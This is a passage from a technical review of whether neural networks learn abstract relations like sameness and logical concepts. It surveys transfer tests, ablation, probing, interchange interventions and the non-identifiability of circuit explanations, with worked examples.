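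Making the patterns themselves larger did not impair learning. A pattern 3 pixels wide has 512 possible forms and one 7 pixels wide has more than 500 trillion, so the networks can't have been memorising individual patterns. Ricci and colleagues propose that they learned "subtraction templates", which add up the pixels in one region and subtract those in another, giving zero if the two patterns are identical. A template would work for patterns the network has never seen, but only at one displacement between them, so each displacement would need its own template. For patterns 4 pixels wide, there are about 13,000 possible displacements in a 60-pixel picture and about 125,000 in a 180-pixel one.

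*Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* notes that others soon cited these studies as evidence that feed-forward networks can't learn same-different relations at all, or at least not efficiently. That view did not last. According to *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts*, larger convolutional networks pretrained to classify photographs exceeded 95% accuracy on four of the 23 problems, although they needed 400,000 training images.

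The same review describes a method that solved many of the same-different problems from only 20 images. It first replaced each picture with the strength of its Fourier components, the waves that add up to the picture. If a picture contains a shape and an identical copy displaced by d, the strength of the wave with frequency f is that of the single shape multiplied by

2 |cos(π f·d)|.

This factor produces regular stripes for any shape. A classifier trained on the result only has to detect stripes, because the hand-written transform has already compared the shapes.

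Accuracy on new shapes in a familiar style was also weak evidence that a network had learned an abstract relation. *The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory* (2023) describes convolutional networks trained to compare irregular closed shapes. They usually classified similar-looking shapes correctly but misclassified the same relation when it was drawn with lines or arrows.

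### Equality between vectors

Around 2000, in an older version of the dispute that didn't involve pictures, Gary Marcus argued that standard networks couldn't learn a general rule of identity without built-in symbolic operations. Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, traced the networks' failures to how the experimenters had encoded the objects. If each object has its own input unit, the weights from a new object's unit stay at their random starting values, as they did for the green mark that never appeared at position 3. Features such as "is a circle" cause the same problem if no training object has them.

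Geiger and colleagues instead represented each object as a list of random numbers, so that every object used every input. A small ReLU network can then compute equality by adding up

ReLU(aᵢ − bᵢ) + ReLU(bᵢ − aᵢ)

over all the positions i in the two lists. Each term is the absolute difference between two numbers, so the total is zero only if the lists are identical. With inputs of 0 and 1, one term of this sum is one of the networks for XOR.

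One experiment tested whether training would find a solution. Networks with 100 hidden units were trained on pairs of 10-number lists and tested on lists that had never appeared in training. They beat chance almost immediately and came close to perfect accuracy after 1,000 or more examples. They learned faster if earlier training had adjusted the lists to encode properties. In a second task, a network with loops learned to complete sequences of the form ABA with new items. It was trained on 380 different sequences, all correct, and needed many passes through them.

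In the third, hierarchical task, the input was two pairs, and the right answer was "yes" if both pairs matched or neither did. A network with two hidden layers took more than 20,000 examples to learn this. Geiger and colleagues also applied a network trained only on simple equality three times, once to each pair and once to the two results. This did better than chance without any training on the new task, and was nearly perfect within 2,000 examples. But they had connected the three copies by hand, so the network didn't have to discover the hierarchy.

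These results refute the claim that networks need a built-in symbol for equality to generalise to new objects. They are weaker evidence that the networks learned exact equality. If each number has a standard deviation of 1, two random lists of ten numbers are typically about 4.5 apart, so a network that answered "same" for any distance below 1 would pass nearly every test. It would have learned "similar", which differs from "same" only when two objects are nearly identical. Geiger and colleagues claim only that the networks have learned equality "or at least how to simulate that relation".

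### Pretrained vision models

The best results with pictures came from networks that had already learned from a very large number of images. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues, 2023) compared convolutional networks with vision transformers. A vision transformer divides a picture into patches, and its attention heads let the activity for one patch depend on any other patch, however far away. Some networks started from random weights. Others had already learned to label photographs or, in a method called CLIP, to match 400 million pictures with their captions.

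The researchers then trained the networks on 6,400 pictures of two objects from one of four sets: squiggles, handwritten characters, coloured shapes or photographs of objects. No object in the test pictures had appeared in this training. Starting from random weights, both kinds of network stayed at chance on squiggles, as in 2018. The table gives the accuracy of the CLIP vision transformer, as the median of five runs:

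| Trained on | Squiggles | Characters | Coloured shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6% | 97.7% | 99.1% | 96.7% |
| Characters | 55.3% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 91.2% |
| Coloured shapes | 50.0% | 55.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Photographs | 50.0% | 68.0% | 99.8% | 100% |

The network trained on squiggles transferred to all the other kinds of object, although one run in five did much worse. The network trained on photographs had perfect accuracy on new photographs but chance accuracy on squiggles. The four networks would have looked equally good if tested only on new objects of the kind they were trained on.

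In all four sets, "same" meant identical pixel for pixel, so a network could have passed by matching small patches. Tartaglini and colleagues therefore also tested the networks on realistic pictures of three-dimensional objects on a table, where two copies of an object differ in rotation and lighting. Without further training, the CLIP vision transformers scored 80% to 90%. The convolutional networks didn't transfer reliably.

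A further test showed why training on coloured shapes transferred so badly. In the training set, "different" objects always differed in colour, texture and shape, so a network could answer correctly by comparing colours alone. When Tartaglini and colleagues varied the three properties separately, a transformer trained from random weights answered "same" for 86% of the pairs that shared only a colour. The CLIP transformer, which had made no errors on ordinary test pictures, answered "same" for 89% of the pairs that shared colour and texture but differed in shape. After training on plain grey versions of the shapes, it did so for only 2%.

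Pretraining makes these results harder to interpret. Before the CLIP transformer was trained on the task, a linear probe on its final activations could already tell same from different with 80% to 100% accuracy on new objects of the same kind. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that captions with phrases like "two of" may have helped. Nobody can easily check which comparisons the network had already learned from its 400 million pretraining pictures, so training on the squiggles may only have led it to use an ability it already had.

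### Two stages inside a vision transformer

Because different algorithms can give the same answers, *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2024) examined the internal computations of some of these networks. Each object in the pictures had one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colours. Two objects counted as different even if they differed only in shape or only in colour, so comparing colours alone would not be enough. In a harder task, similar to Geiger and colleagues' hierarchical one, each picture had two pairs of objects, and the network had to determine whether both pairs showed the same relation.

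The CLIP transformer processed the objects in two stages. In roughly the first half of the layers, each object's patches attended mostly to one another. Attention then shifted to the other object in the pair and, in the harder task, to the other pair. During the first stage, the network stored shape and colour in separate parts of its activity. Lepori and colleagues copied one object's colour into another's activity without disturbing the second object's shape, and the network's answer changed accordingly.

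They then tested how abstract the comparison was by inserting shapes and colours that no real object had. Adding the activity patterns of two known colours produced a new "colour" that the network compared well, and blends of two colours worked to some extent. Completely random patterns failed. The comparison therefore extends beyond the colours and shapes in the pictures, but it falls short of "for every property", which would require it to work for arbitrary values.

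The harder task requires the network to first work out whether each pair matches. A linear probe could decode this from about the fifth layer onwards. Adding the probe's direction for "different" to the activity of a matching pair made the network treat the pair as different, whatever the pair looked like. This worked reliably only at the fifth layer, although the probe remained accurate in later layers. Adding the direction for "same" to a matching pair had little effect. These interventions are much better evidence for an internal concept of sameness than accuracy on new objects, but the concept is a direction in a layer's activity rather than a single unit.

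Training didn't always produce these stages. Transformers that started from random weights reached only 76.5% accuracy on the simple task and performed at chance on the harder one. Extra training objectives that separated shape from colour and pushed attention through the stages in order raised accuracy on the harder task to 94.1%, but accuracy was only 77.4% on new combinations of familiar shapes and colours.

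### Recent results

Pretraining on millions of pictures isn't the only remedy. Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, returned to the small convolutional networks of 2018 and changed only the training algorithm. They used ten versions of the task, each with its own kind of shape. Ordinary training looks for weights φ that minimise the total error, Σ L_t(φ), over the versions t. Meta-learning instead looks for starting weights θ that minimise

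Σ L_t(θ − α∇L_t(θ)),

which is the total error after a step of gradient descent on each version. It therefore rewards weights that adapt quickly to any kind of shape.

With ordinary training, the networks stayed near chance on most versions, but a network with six convolutional layers was almost perfect after meta-learning on the same pictures. Gupta and colleagues then left each kind of shape out of training in turn and tested the network on it. Accuracy was about 95% or higher for seven of the ten kinds, and lower but above chance for arrows, lines and scrambled shapes. The method makes this transfer easier by letting the network adjust its weights on four to ten labelled examples before it answers. The network could learn from those examples which features to compare in an unfamiliar kind of shape.

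Later research also tests relations in which the order of the objects matters. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) tests whether a small transformer can tell which of two objects is on the left when the two never appeared together in training. When the researchers removed the parts of its attention calculation that depend on position, its accuracy in judging left from right on new pairs fell to 50%, but it could still recognise which two objects were present.

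Standard architectures can learn "same" well enough to apply it to new kinds of object, but for pictures they have so far needed extensive pretraining or a training method that rewards generalisation. Small vision networks trained in the usual way on a few thousand pictures still tend to learn something narrower.

### What the architecture can express

Theoretical results establish exactly which first-order concepts graph neural networks can represent. A graph neural network takes a set of nodes, some joined by edges, and repeatedly updates each node's activity from its own activity and the sum of its neighbours' activities. It uses the same weights at every node, so it accepts graphs of any size. No single Boolean formula can therefore replace a first-order concept on graphs of every size.

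In *The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* (2020), Barceló and a partly different team from the one that compiled circuits into ReLU networks asked which first-order concepts these networks can express. The answer is exactly those in *graded modal logic*, whose formulas can only move from a node to its neighbours and count them. "This node is red and has at least two blue neighbours" is an example. If c is the number of blue neighbours, then

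ReLU(c − 1) − ReLU(c − 2)

is 1 when c is at least 2 and 0 otherwise, and a further unit can combine this with "red".

No such network can express the seemingly simpler concept "this node is red and there is a blue node somewhere in the graph". The concept is false in a graph with just one red node and true in a graph with a red node and an unconnected blue one. But the red node receives no information from other nodes in either graph, so the network must classify it the same way in both. Barceló's team proved that adding a *readout*, which also gives every node the sum of all activities in the graph, lets the network express any first-order concept that needs only two variables, including concepts that involve counting.

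Even then, the network can't learn some concepts. For example, six identical nodes can be joined in a single ring or in two separate triangles. Every node has two neighbours in either graph, so all the nodes have the same activity, and the network can't detect whether a node belongs to a triangle. Defining a triangle takes three variables, because the definition is "x, y and z are all joined to each other".

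The theorem establishes which concepts some setting of the weights can express, so the team also trained networks on the example of the red and blue nodes to test whether training could find such a concept. With a readout, a single-layer network learned the concept perfectly, and it transferred to larger graphs than those in training. Without a readout, seven-layer networks couldn't fit even the training data when the nodes formed a long line. Gradient descent can therefore find a simple first-order concept when the architecture allows it. But the readout's sum over all nodes is already close to "there exists", so training only had to learn which property to look for.

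### Designing a held-out test

A good transfer test changes the objects, their number and their arrangement, because each change rules out a different explanation:

| What changes | What success counts against | What could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Memorised objects or pairs | Comparing one property, if "different" pairs always differ in it |
| Style of drawing | Dependence on one kind of outline or texture | Matching small patches pixel by pixel |
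| Number of objects | A formula limited to the numbers seen in training | Comparing totals, such as the number of red and green marks |
| Arrangement | A separate template for each familiar displacement | Weights that the architecture applies at every position |

New values should also lie outside the range of those used in training, so that a network can't succeed by interpolating, as it could have in the coloured-bar task. *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* studies a stricter design, in which one feature keeps the same value throughout training and changes only in the test. Success then depends on the network's inductive bias, because the training data contain no information about that feature's effect.

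The choice of negative examples matters as much as the choice of new objects. Suppose a network trained on displays of five points must judge whether every green point is also red in displays of 20. If each point is independently green with probability 1/2 and red with probability 1/2, a random display has an average of five violations, meaning green points that are not red. A network that accepted displays with up to two violations would still reject about 91% of the displays it should reject. Testing it on displays with exactly one violation would reveal the error, because it would accept all of them.

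Displays with no green points are also useful. The sentence is true of them because nothing violates it. A network that had learned "there are green points, and they are red" would reject them, although it might match the first-order sentence on every other display in the test.

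## Interventions: does the network use the unit as the concept?

A network could pass all of these transfer tests, contain a unit that is active exactly when every green point is also red, and still compute its answers without using that unit. An experimenter can check by keeping the input fixed and changing the unit's activity. The simplest change is to silence the unit, but giving it the value it would have had for a different input is more informative.

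### Removing units from image classifiers

Ablation means holding a unit at a fixed value, usually zero, whatever the input is. The experimenter then runs the network without retraining it and records what it now gets wrong.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used ablation to test whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than units that respond to many. They compared a unit's average activity on its preferred class, μ_max, with its average on all the other classes, μ_rest:

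selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

A unit that averages 0.9 on pictures of cats and 0.1 on everything else has a selectivity score of 0.8. If a network relied mainly on selective units, removing them should harm its performance the most. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and harm was only 0.095, and removing many of the highly selective units had almost no effect. In networks trained on small colour photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less harm than removing others. Most of this negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship.

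The signs of Belfiore and colleagues' logical cells also separate some classes from others, so these results suggest that a layer may contain many logical cells without depending on them. But Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity only for classes, and they say it is unclear whether their result extends to features such as "has wheels".

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) replied that overall accuracy is the wrong measure. Removing a single unit often significantly reduced accuracy on a few classes, and the unit's selectivity predicted this damage reasonably well. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) notes that gains on other classes can cancel the loss, and finds that selectivity matters for learning during the first passes through the data. A unit might therefore match a concept because the concept helped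 the network early in training, even if the finished network no longer needs it. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) notes that ablation can't detect this, because it tests only the finished network.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) report the clearest results for particular classes in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*. They used a convolutional network that sorts pictures into 365 types of scene and has 512 units in its last convolutional layer. For each type, they ranked the units by how much removing each one hurt the network's performance on training pictures, then removed groups of units and tested the network on other pictures. The four most important units for "ski resort" responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

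| Units remaining | Telling ski resorts from other scenes (chance 50%) | Choosing among all 365 types (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The result for ski resorts was typical. Averaged over all 365 types, removing a type's 20 most important units reduced accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 instead lowered accuracy by only 3.6 percentage points.

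The network therefore uses these units, and for specific classes. But the ablation accuracies in the table don't show whether it combines them logically. Suppose the score for "ski resort" is either ReLU(snow + mountain − 1), which is an AND, or the average, (snow + mountain)/2. With both features present, both formulas give 1. Deleting the snow unit reduces the AND to 0 and the average to 0.5. Deleting the mountain unit as well leaves the AND at 0 but reduces the average to 0. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would have to compare scores after deleting each unit alone and both together.

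### How ablation can mislead

Ablation can also miss units that a network does use. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) explains one reason in logical terms. Suppose two units feed a later one, which combines them by AND, by OR or by adding them. An experimenter can start with both on and switch one off, or start with both off and switch one on:

| Later unit | Both on | One switched off | Both off | One switched on |
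|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Switching a unit off reveals the inputs to an AND but not the inputs to an OR, because either input is enough to keep the OR true. Switching a unit on has the opposite limitation. Most methods for finding the important parts of a network switch parts off, so they miss redundant ones. Doing both can also reveal which operation joins the units, since the three rows of the table differ.

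Some training methods encourage redundancy, such as *dropout*, which switches off a random share of the units at each training step. Morcos and colleagues reasoned that a network could compensate by copying information into just enough units to withstand this loss. They used dropout to train networks on digits with random labels, which the networks could only memorise. These networks lost little accuracy until the share of units removed exceeded the share dropped in training, after which accuracy fell quickly.

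When one part of a network is removed, other parts may also change their activity in ways that make up for the loss. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reviews examples from language models, including backup components that become active only after the main ones are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for such backups by removing the main components, then measuring which remaining components have become important.

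A third difficulty is that setting a unit to zero may not make it "false". The tanh units in Belfiore and colleagues' networks settle near −1 or +1, so 0 stands for neither truth value. Researchers sometimes set a unit to its average activity instead, but the average may be just as unnatural for a unit that is always near −1 or +1. The choice can greatly affect the results. In the networks trained on colour photographs, Morcos and colleagues found that setting units to their averages did more damage than setting them to zero. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* treats the two methods as different doses of the same intervention, some large enough to push activity outside its normal range.

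### Four tests for a concept

Even a successful ablation shows only that the network depends on a unit, not that it uses the unit as a concept. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022) takes a stricter standard from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. In Fodor's theory, concepts apply to things in the world, are constituents of more complex concepts, and act as causes and effects in thought. The paper turns these requirements into four tests that a simple symbolic program would pass automatically.

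Their pictures showed groups of shapes in 18 classes with invented names. Each class was an AND of three of eight atomic concepts: a layout (horizontal, vertical or ring), a shape (rectangle, oval or polygon) and a stroke (clean or fuzzy). A "dax", for example, was a horizontal arrangement of ovals with clean edges. Each class had 1,000 training pictures.

Lovering and Pavlick tested five vision networks. They left the weights of three pretrained networks unchanged. One of these had been trained to label photographs and two with CLIP. They trained the other two, a residual network and a small convolutional network, from random weights on the 18 classes. For every network, a linear classifier predicted the class from the final activations, and linear probes predicted the atomic concepts.

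They removed a concept using iterative nullspace projection, which trains a linear classifier to detect the concept and then deletes the part of the activity that lies along the classifier's direction. For example, if the activity is (3, 1) and the classifier uses only the first number, the deletion leaves (0, 1).

| Test | Procedure | What a network must do to pass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Change one atomic concept in a picture and keep everything else the same | Give the correct class for each version | About 98% correct |
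| Same type in every context | Train probes on some classes and test them on others | Allow the probes to work in the new classes | About 75% in the hard setting |
| Modularity | Remove one concept, such as layout, from the activity | Lose the layout but keep shape and stroke readable by the probes | Mostly passed |
| Causality | Remove one concept, such as layout, from the activity | Choose classes with the right shape and stroke but a random layout | All five networks failed |

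The grounding test measures only behaviour. The networks did worse on it when colour offered a shortcut. Lovering and Pavlick gave each class its own colour in 99% of the training pictures, then tested the networks on pictures in which colour no longer indicated the class. The pretrained networks still got about 75% right, compared with the 5.6% expected by chance.

In the hard setting of the second test, a probe learned each concept from a single class. It might learn "horizontal", "vertical" and "ring" only from clean-edged ovals and then be tested on fuzzy rectangles. Chance is 33% for layout and shape and 50% for stroke, so 75% accuracy shows substantial transfer. The probes did better when they had seen 15 of the 18 classes. The networks also did worse in the hard setting of the modularity test, where removing one concept sometimes damaged another.

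Only the causality test bears on whether the network uses the concept. With layout removed, the class classifier should have been unable to tell a dax from a class that differs only in layout, but its choices matched the true layout far more often than chance. Removing more directions reduced its accuracy for every concept, including those it should have left intact.

Lovering and Pavlick conclude that the classifier relies on a different part of the activity from the one the probes read. They suggest that a network may represent "horizontal" and "oval" separately and also have a single symbol for "horizontal and oval", with only the single symbol affecting the answer. Such a network would contain the parts of a conjunction without using them at the point where it produces its answer.

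But this explanation fits some of the networks better than others. The three pretrained networks had never been trained on these classes, so they were unlikely to have developed a separate representation of a dax. They failed the test anyway. Lovering and Pavlick acknowledge that the removal method may be at fault, since it deletes only what a linear classifier can detect. They also treated each network as a whole and changed only its final activations. Newer, non-linear methods might give a different result.

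The contrast between the last two tests may also be partly due to their design. Linear classifiers trained for the same concept on the same pictures tend to find similar directions, so deleting the direction is almost certain to make the probe fail. This makes part of the modularity test easy to pass. The class classifier was trained for a different purpose and may still use information about the layout from other directions, which the deletion would have missed.

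Lovering and Pavlick also considered whether a network combines the atomic concepts in earlier layers and no longer uses them by the last one. To test this, they trained probes at each layer. Whole classes became recognisable only in later layers than their atomic concepts, and the accuracy for classes was close to that expected from combining the atomic-concept probes' answers. For example, combining three probes that are each right 90% of the time and make independent errors would give 73% accuracy. But the class classifiers and the combined probes made mistakes on different pictures until the final layer, with the possible exception of one CLIP network. Lovering and Pavlick call this result inconclusive because two classifiers that are both guessing will also disagree.

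### Swapping a value between two inputs

Removing a concept from a representation (concept erasure) tests whether the attribute can still be recovered, while swapping its value (an interchange intervention) tests whether an internal variable plays a proposed causal role (*Inference Dynamics*, 2026). To make the swap, the experimenter runs the network on one input, the *source*, and records the activity of interest, then runs the network on a second input, the *base*, with that activity set to its recorded value. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) made agreement between a network and an algorithm under such swaps the criterion for saying that the network implements the algorithm.

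Take a network for "(a and b) or c" with a hidden unit u = ReLU(a + b − 1). It answers "yes" when u + c is greater than 0.5. To test whether it uses u as "a and b":

1. Choose a base input, a = 1, b = 1, c = 0. The network answers "yes" because a and b are both present.
2. Choose a source input, a = 1, b = 0, c = 1. The network again answers "yes", this time because of c.
3. Work out the prediction. In the formula for the base input, replace the value of "a and b" with its value in the source, which is false. As c is false in the base, "false or false" gives "no".
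4. Run the source input and record u, which is 0. Then run the base input with u held at 0. The total is 0 + 0, so the network answers "no", as predicted.

The network outputs "yes" for each input on its own but "no" when the swap combines them. If u had been an early copy of the answer, as some of Belfiore and colleagues' logical cells may be, the swap would have transferred a "yes".

Ablation can't always make such distinctions. Consider two other networks that also compute "(a and b) or c". In one, the unit under test just passes a along, and the next layer combines it with b. In the other, the unit computes "a and b and not c". Deleting the unit has exactly the same effect in all three networks, for all eight inputs: the answer is now "yes" only if c is true. Swaps tell them apart. Inputs are written in the order a, b, c:

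| What the unit carries | Answer after deletion | Base 110, source 101 (prediction: no) | Base 110, source 111 (prediction: yes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | same as c | no | yes |
| a | same as c | **yes** | yes |
| a and b and not c | same as c | no | **no** |

The answers in bold contradict the hypothesis that the unit carries "a and b". Deletion sets the unit to the same value every time, so it can't show what different values mean. A swap transfers whatever the unit carries, including a value of 1 when the base input would have given 0.

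Researchers usually repeat the swap for many pairs of inputs and report how often the network gives the predicted answer, which is called *interchange intervention accuracy*. This figure needs a baseline because a swap often leaves the predicted answer unchanged. With eight inputs there are 64 possible pairs of base and source, and even a unit with no connection to the output would pass 52 of the swaps (81%). The unit that carries only a passes 56 (88%), the one for "a and b and not c" passes 60 (94%), and the one for "a and b" passes all 64. Choosing pairs so that the prediction changes half the time would reduce the unconnected unit's score to 50%.

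Whatever the hypothesis, swaps have one advantage over ablation because the inserted value comes from a real input. There may still be no input that produces that value together with the rest of the network's activity. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) discusses this problem.

### When the concept isn't in one unit

A failed swap might mean only that the experimenter chose the wrong part of the network. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network for "a and b" that has two hidden units:

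h₁ = 0.94a − 0.34b

h₂ = 0.34a + 0.94b.

The network answers "yes" when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8, which happens only if a and b are both 1. Suppose h₁ seems to carry a. Take a = 0, b = 1 as the base and a = 1, b = 1 as the source. If h₁ carried a, copying its value from the source into the base would produce "yes". But h₁ is 0.60 in the source and h₂ is 0.94 in the base. Their sum is 1.54, so the network still answers "no".

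The two units are a and b rotated by 20 degrees. If the experimenter rotates the activity back, swaps the first coordinate and then restores the rotation, h₁ becomes 0.60 and h₂ becomes 1.28. These add up to 1.88, and the network answers "yes". The network used a as a separate value, represented along a direction that involved both units.

In larger networks, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Geiger and colleagues' method, *distributed alignment search*, learns it by gradient descent. Training adjusts only the rotation, not the network's weights, so that swaps along the chosen directions produce the answers that a proposed algorithm predicts.

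They tried it on the hierarchical equality task from the previous section, which compares two pairs of objects. Their networks solved the task perfectly. In the first layer of a network with 16 units per layer, they found directions for "the left pair matches" and "the right pair matches" that passed 100% of swaps, where chance is about 50%. A search through groups of individual units reached only 60%, and the units closest to the learned directions reached 73%. The network therefore used both relations, but an experimenter who tested only individual units would have missed them.

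Geiger and colleagues also checked whether the direction for "the left pair matches" actually stored the objects themselves. They searched within it for the identity of the first object and scored 51%, no better than chance. They concluded that the network had encoded an abstract relation.

The same check gave a different result for BERT, a language model tested on pairs of sentences. The sentences in each pair differed in one word, as in "someone in a taxi" and "someone in a car", and the model had to decide whether the first entailed the second. Negation reverses the answer, so the correct label is in effect an XOR of "the first word entails the second" and "there is a negation". The search found directions for both values that passed 100% of swaps. But the supposed entailment relation split into the identities of the two words, with scores of 97% to 98%. The activity stored the two words,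 from which a later layer could compute the relation. Someone relying on the swap test alone would have concluded that the layer contained a more abstract concept than it did.

These figures are the best of three runs, and Geiger and colleagues measured them on the same data they used to learn the rotation. The search can also create effects itself, much as a probe can compute a concept itself. On untrained networks, the search achieved nothing when the hidden layers were small, but its scores rose when the layers were orders of magnitude larger than the input.

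### Swap tests on logical formulas

In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) applied these methods to almost the same formula as in the worked example. They trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, to read six symbols and decide whether "(a and b) or c" was true. The conditions a and b each meant that two particular symbols differed, and c meant that another two were the same. The model learned only from the correct answers and reached 99.7% accuracy.

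They first looked for a direction that carried the final answer. One candidate in the seventh layer passed about 78% of swaps, but that score alone is hard to interpret. To find out where the candidate failed, they tested swaps both ways between pairs of inputs and looked for large groups in which nearly all the swaps worked. They found two such groups, one in which "a and b" was almost always false and another in which it was almost always true. When "a and b" is false, the answer is the same as c, so the candidate was carrying only c rather than the final answer.

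A short calculation supports this diagnosis. If a, b and c are each true half the time, swapping c alone gives the wrong result only when c is false in the source and the two inputs differ on "a and b". This happens in 1/2 × 3/8, or 19%, of swaps, so a direction for c would pass 81%, close to the 78% observed.

Li and colleagues then found a nearly perfect direction for "a and b" elsewhere in the seventh layer, and an earlier, partial one that led them to "a". They conclude that the model computes "(a and b) or c" rather than the equivalent formula "(a or c) and (b or c)". This is good evidence that a trained network can use a conjunction as an intermediate step, though the network represents it as a direction in its activity rather than as a unit. The evidence against the other formula is weaker, because the searches they report cover "a", "b", "c" and "a and b", but not "a or c".

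In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared two equivalent formulas. Each input was three pairs of vectors. The task was "(p and q) or (q and r)", where p, q and r mean that the first, second and third pairs match, respectively. The equivalent formula was "q and (p or r)". They chose swaps that changed the predicted answer half the time, so an irrelevant direction would score about 50%.

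To check the test itself, they trained networks to use a known formula. They did this with the method of *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), which includes swaps in the training and corrects the network whenever the result differs from the formula's prediction. They then searched the second layer for the intermediate values of each formula, using rotations as Geiger and colleagues had:

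| Formula the network was trained to use | Score for "p and q" with "q and r" | Score for "q" with "p or r" |
|---|---|---|
| (p and q) or (q and r) | about 100% | about 75% |
| q and (p or r) | about 65% | about 100% |

Both networks answered more than 99.9% of ordinary inputs correctly, so accuracy could not show which formula each one used, but the swap test did in both cases.

The results were less clear for networks trained only on the correct answers. The values "q" and "p or r" scored higher, particularly in later layers, but the scores for "p and q" with "q and r" rose early in training and then fell. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the networks learned this second formula first and later stored its values in a form that rotations can't detect. When they replaced the rotations with more flexible, non-linear maps, both formulas scored almost perfectly, even in the networks they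 had trained to use just one of them.

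## Why several logical explanations can pass the same test

Sutter and colleagues compared only two formulas, so their results don't show how many others would have passed. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that a program could list a large share of the possible logical explanations and count those that passed. Very few networks had just one passing explanation. Méloux and colleagues call this lack of a unique explanation *non-identifiability*, a statistical term for parameters that data can't uniquely determine. They count two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms, or if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

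### Every explanation of a small XOR network

Researchers commonly use two strategies to find an algorithm inside a network. They can look for a subnetwork, often called a circuit, that gives the right answers without the rest of the network, and then interpret its units. Or they can propose an algorithm, search for units that carry its intermediate values, and test each candidate with interchange interventions, which swap activity between two inputs.

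Méloux and colleagues tried both strategies on a network with two hidden layers of three units that computed XOR perfectly. For the first strategy, they ran every possible subnetwork on its own, and 85 computed XOR without error. They then looked for ways to read each subnetwork as a set of logic gates. A reading gives each unit a cut-off that divides its activities into 0s and 1s. It also gives each unit a gate that produces those values from the values in the previous layer. The 85 subnetworks averaged 535.8 valid readings each, or about 45,500 in total. For the second strategy, they tested only two formulas for XOR. Of the ways to place these formulas in the network, 159 passed every swap, including at least one for each formula.

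A unit can have several readings because its activity usually takes more than two values. A second XOR network, which Méloux and colleagues describe in an appendix, gives an example. Call the three units in its first hidden layer P, Q and R. In one of its subnetworks, P becomes less active as more inputs are present:

| Inputs present | Activity of P | Value with a cut-off of −0.003 | Value with a cut-off of 0.321 |
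|---|---|---|---|
| neither | above 0.321 | 1 | 1 |
| one | between −0.003 and 0.321 | 1 | 0 |
| both | below −0.003 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate | | "not both" (NAND) | "neither" (NOR) |

Q behaves the same way. XOR is true when NAND ("not both") is true and NOR ("neither") is false, so an interpretation can assign NAND to P and NOR to Q, or the reverse.

Méloux and colleagues list 24 readings of this subnetwork, but these use only six different sets of cut-offs and otherwise differ only in how they name the gates, so the count overstates the disagreement. For example, a later unit computes "NAND or NOR" in some readings and just copies NAND in others. The two descriptions give the same value for every input, because NAND is true whenever NOR is.

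P still computes NAND under some of the six sets of cut-offs and NOR under others. A swap could settle which it is, by taking an input with one feature present, for which the right answer is "yes", and giving P the activity it has when both are present. If P computes NAND, its value changes from 1 to 0 and the answer should become "no". If P computes NOR, its value is 0 in both cases and the answer should stay "yes".

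Méloux and colleagues don't report this swap, but they searched the full network for placements of 56 XOR formulas. They found 12 placements that passed every swap, spread across four formulas. Wherever P appears in these placements, it carries OR or its negation, NOR, while Q always carries AND or its negation. The swaps therefore favour the readings in which P is NOR, but the subnetwork lacks some of the full network's connections, so P may behave slightly differently there. The four formulas are also similar, since each combines an AND with an OR and they differ only in negations and repeated parts.

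The two strategies leave very different amounts of ambiguity. Méloux and colleagues trained networks of this size on a single gate. On average, each network had 107,000 readings but only about 10 placements, spread over 2.7 formulas. Swaps rule out most of the explanations the first strategy allows, but usually leave more than one.

### Wider layers, more gates and real digits

As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one reading. The true numbers of readings are higher because the program skipped subnetworks that used most of the network.

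Training a network on several gates at once had the opposite effect, with the number of explanations falling as the number of gates rose from one to four. Further gates made no significant difference. Méloux and colleagues had expected that a network would use its units more efficiently when it had more to compute. The result is mildly encouraging for real classifiers, which compute many things at once, but these classifiers are also far wider than five units.

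Incomplete training explains little of the ambiguity. Training to a much lower error reduced the number of formulas only modestly. Méloux and colleagues also found several explanations in randomly weighted networks that happened to compute a logic gate. An explanation can therefore pass these tests without describing anything that training produced.

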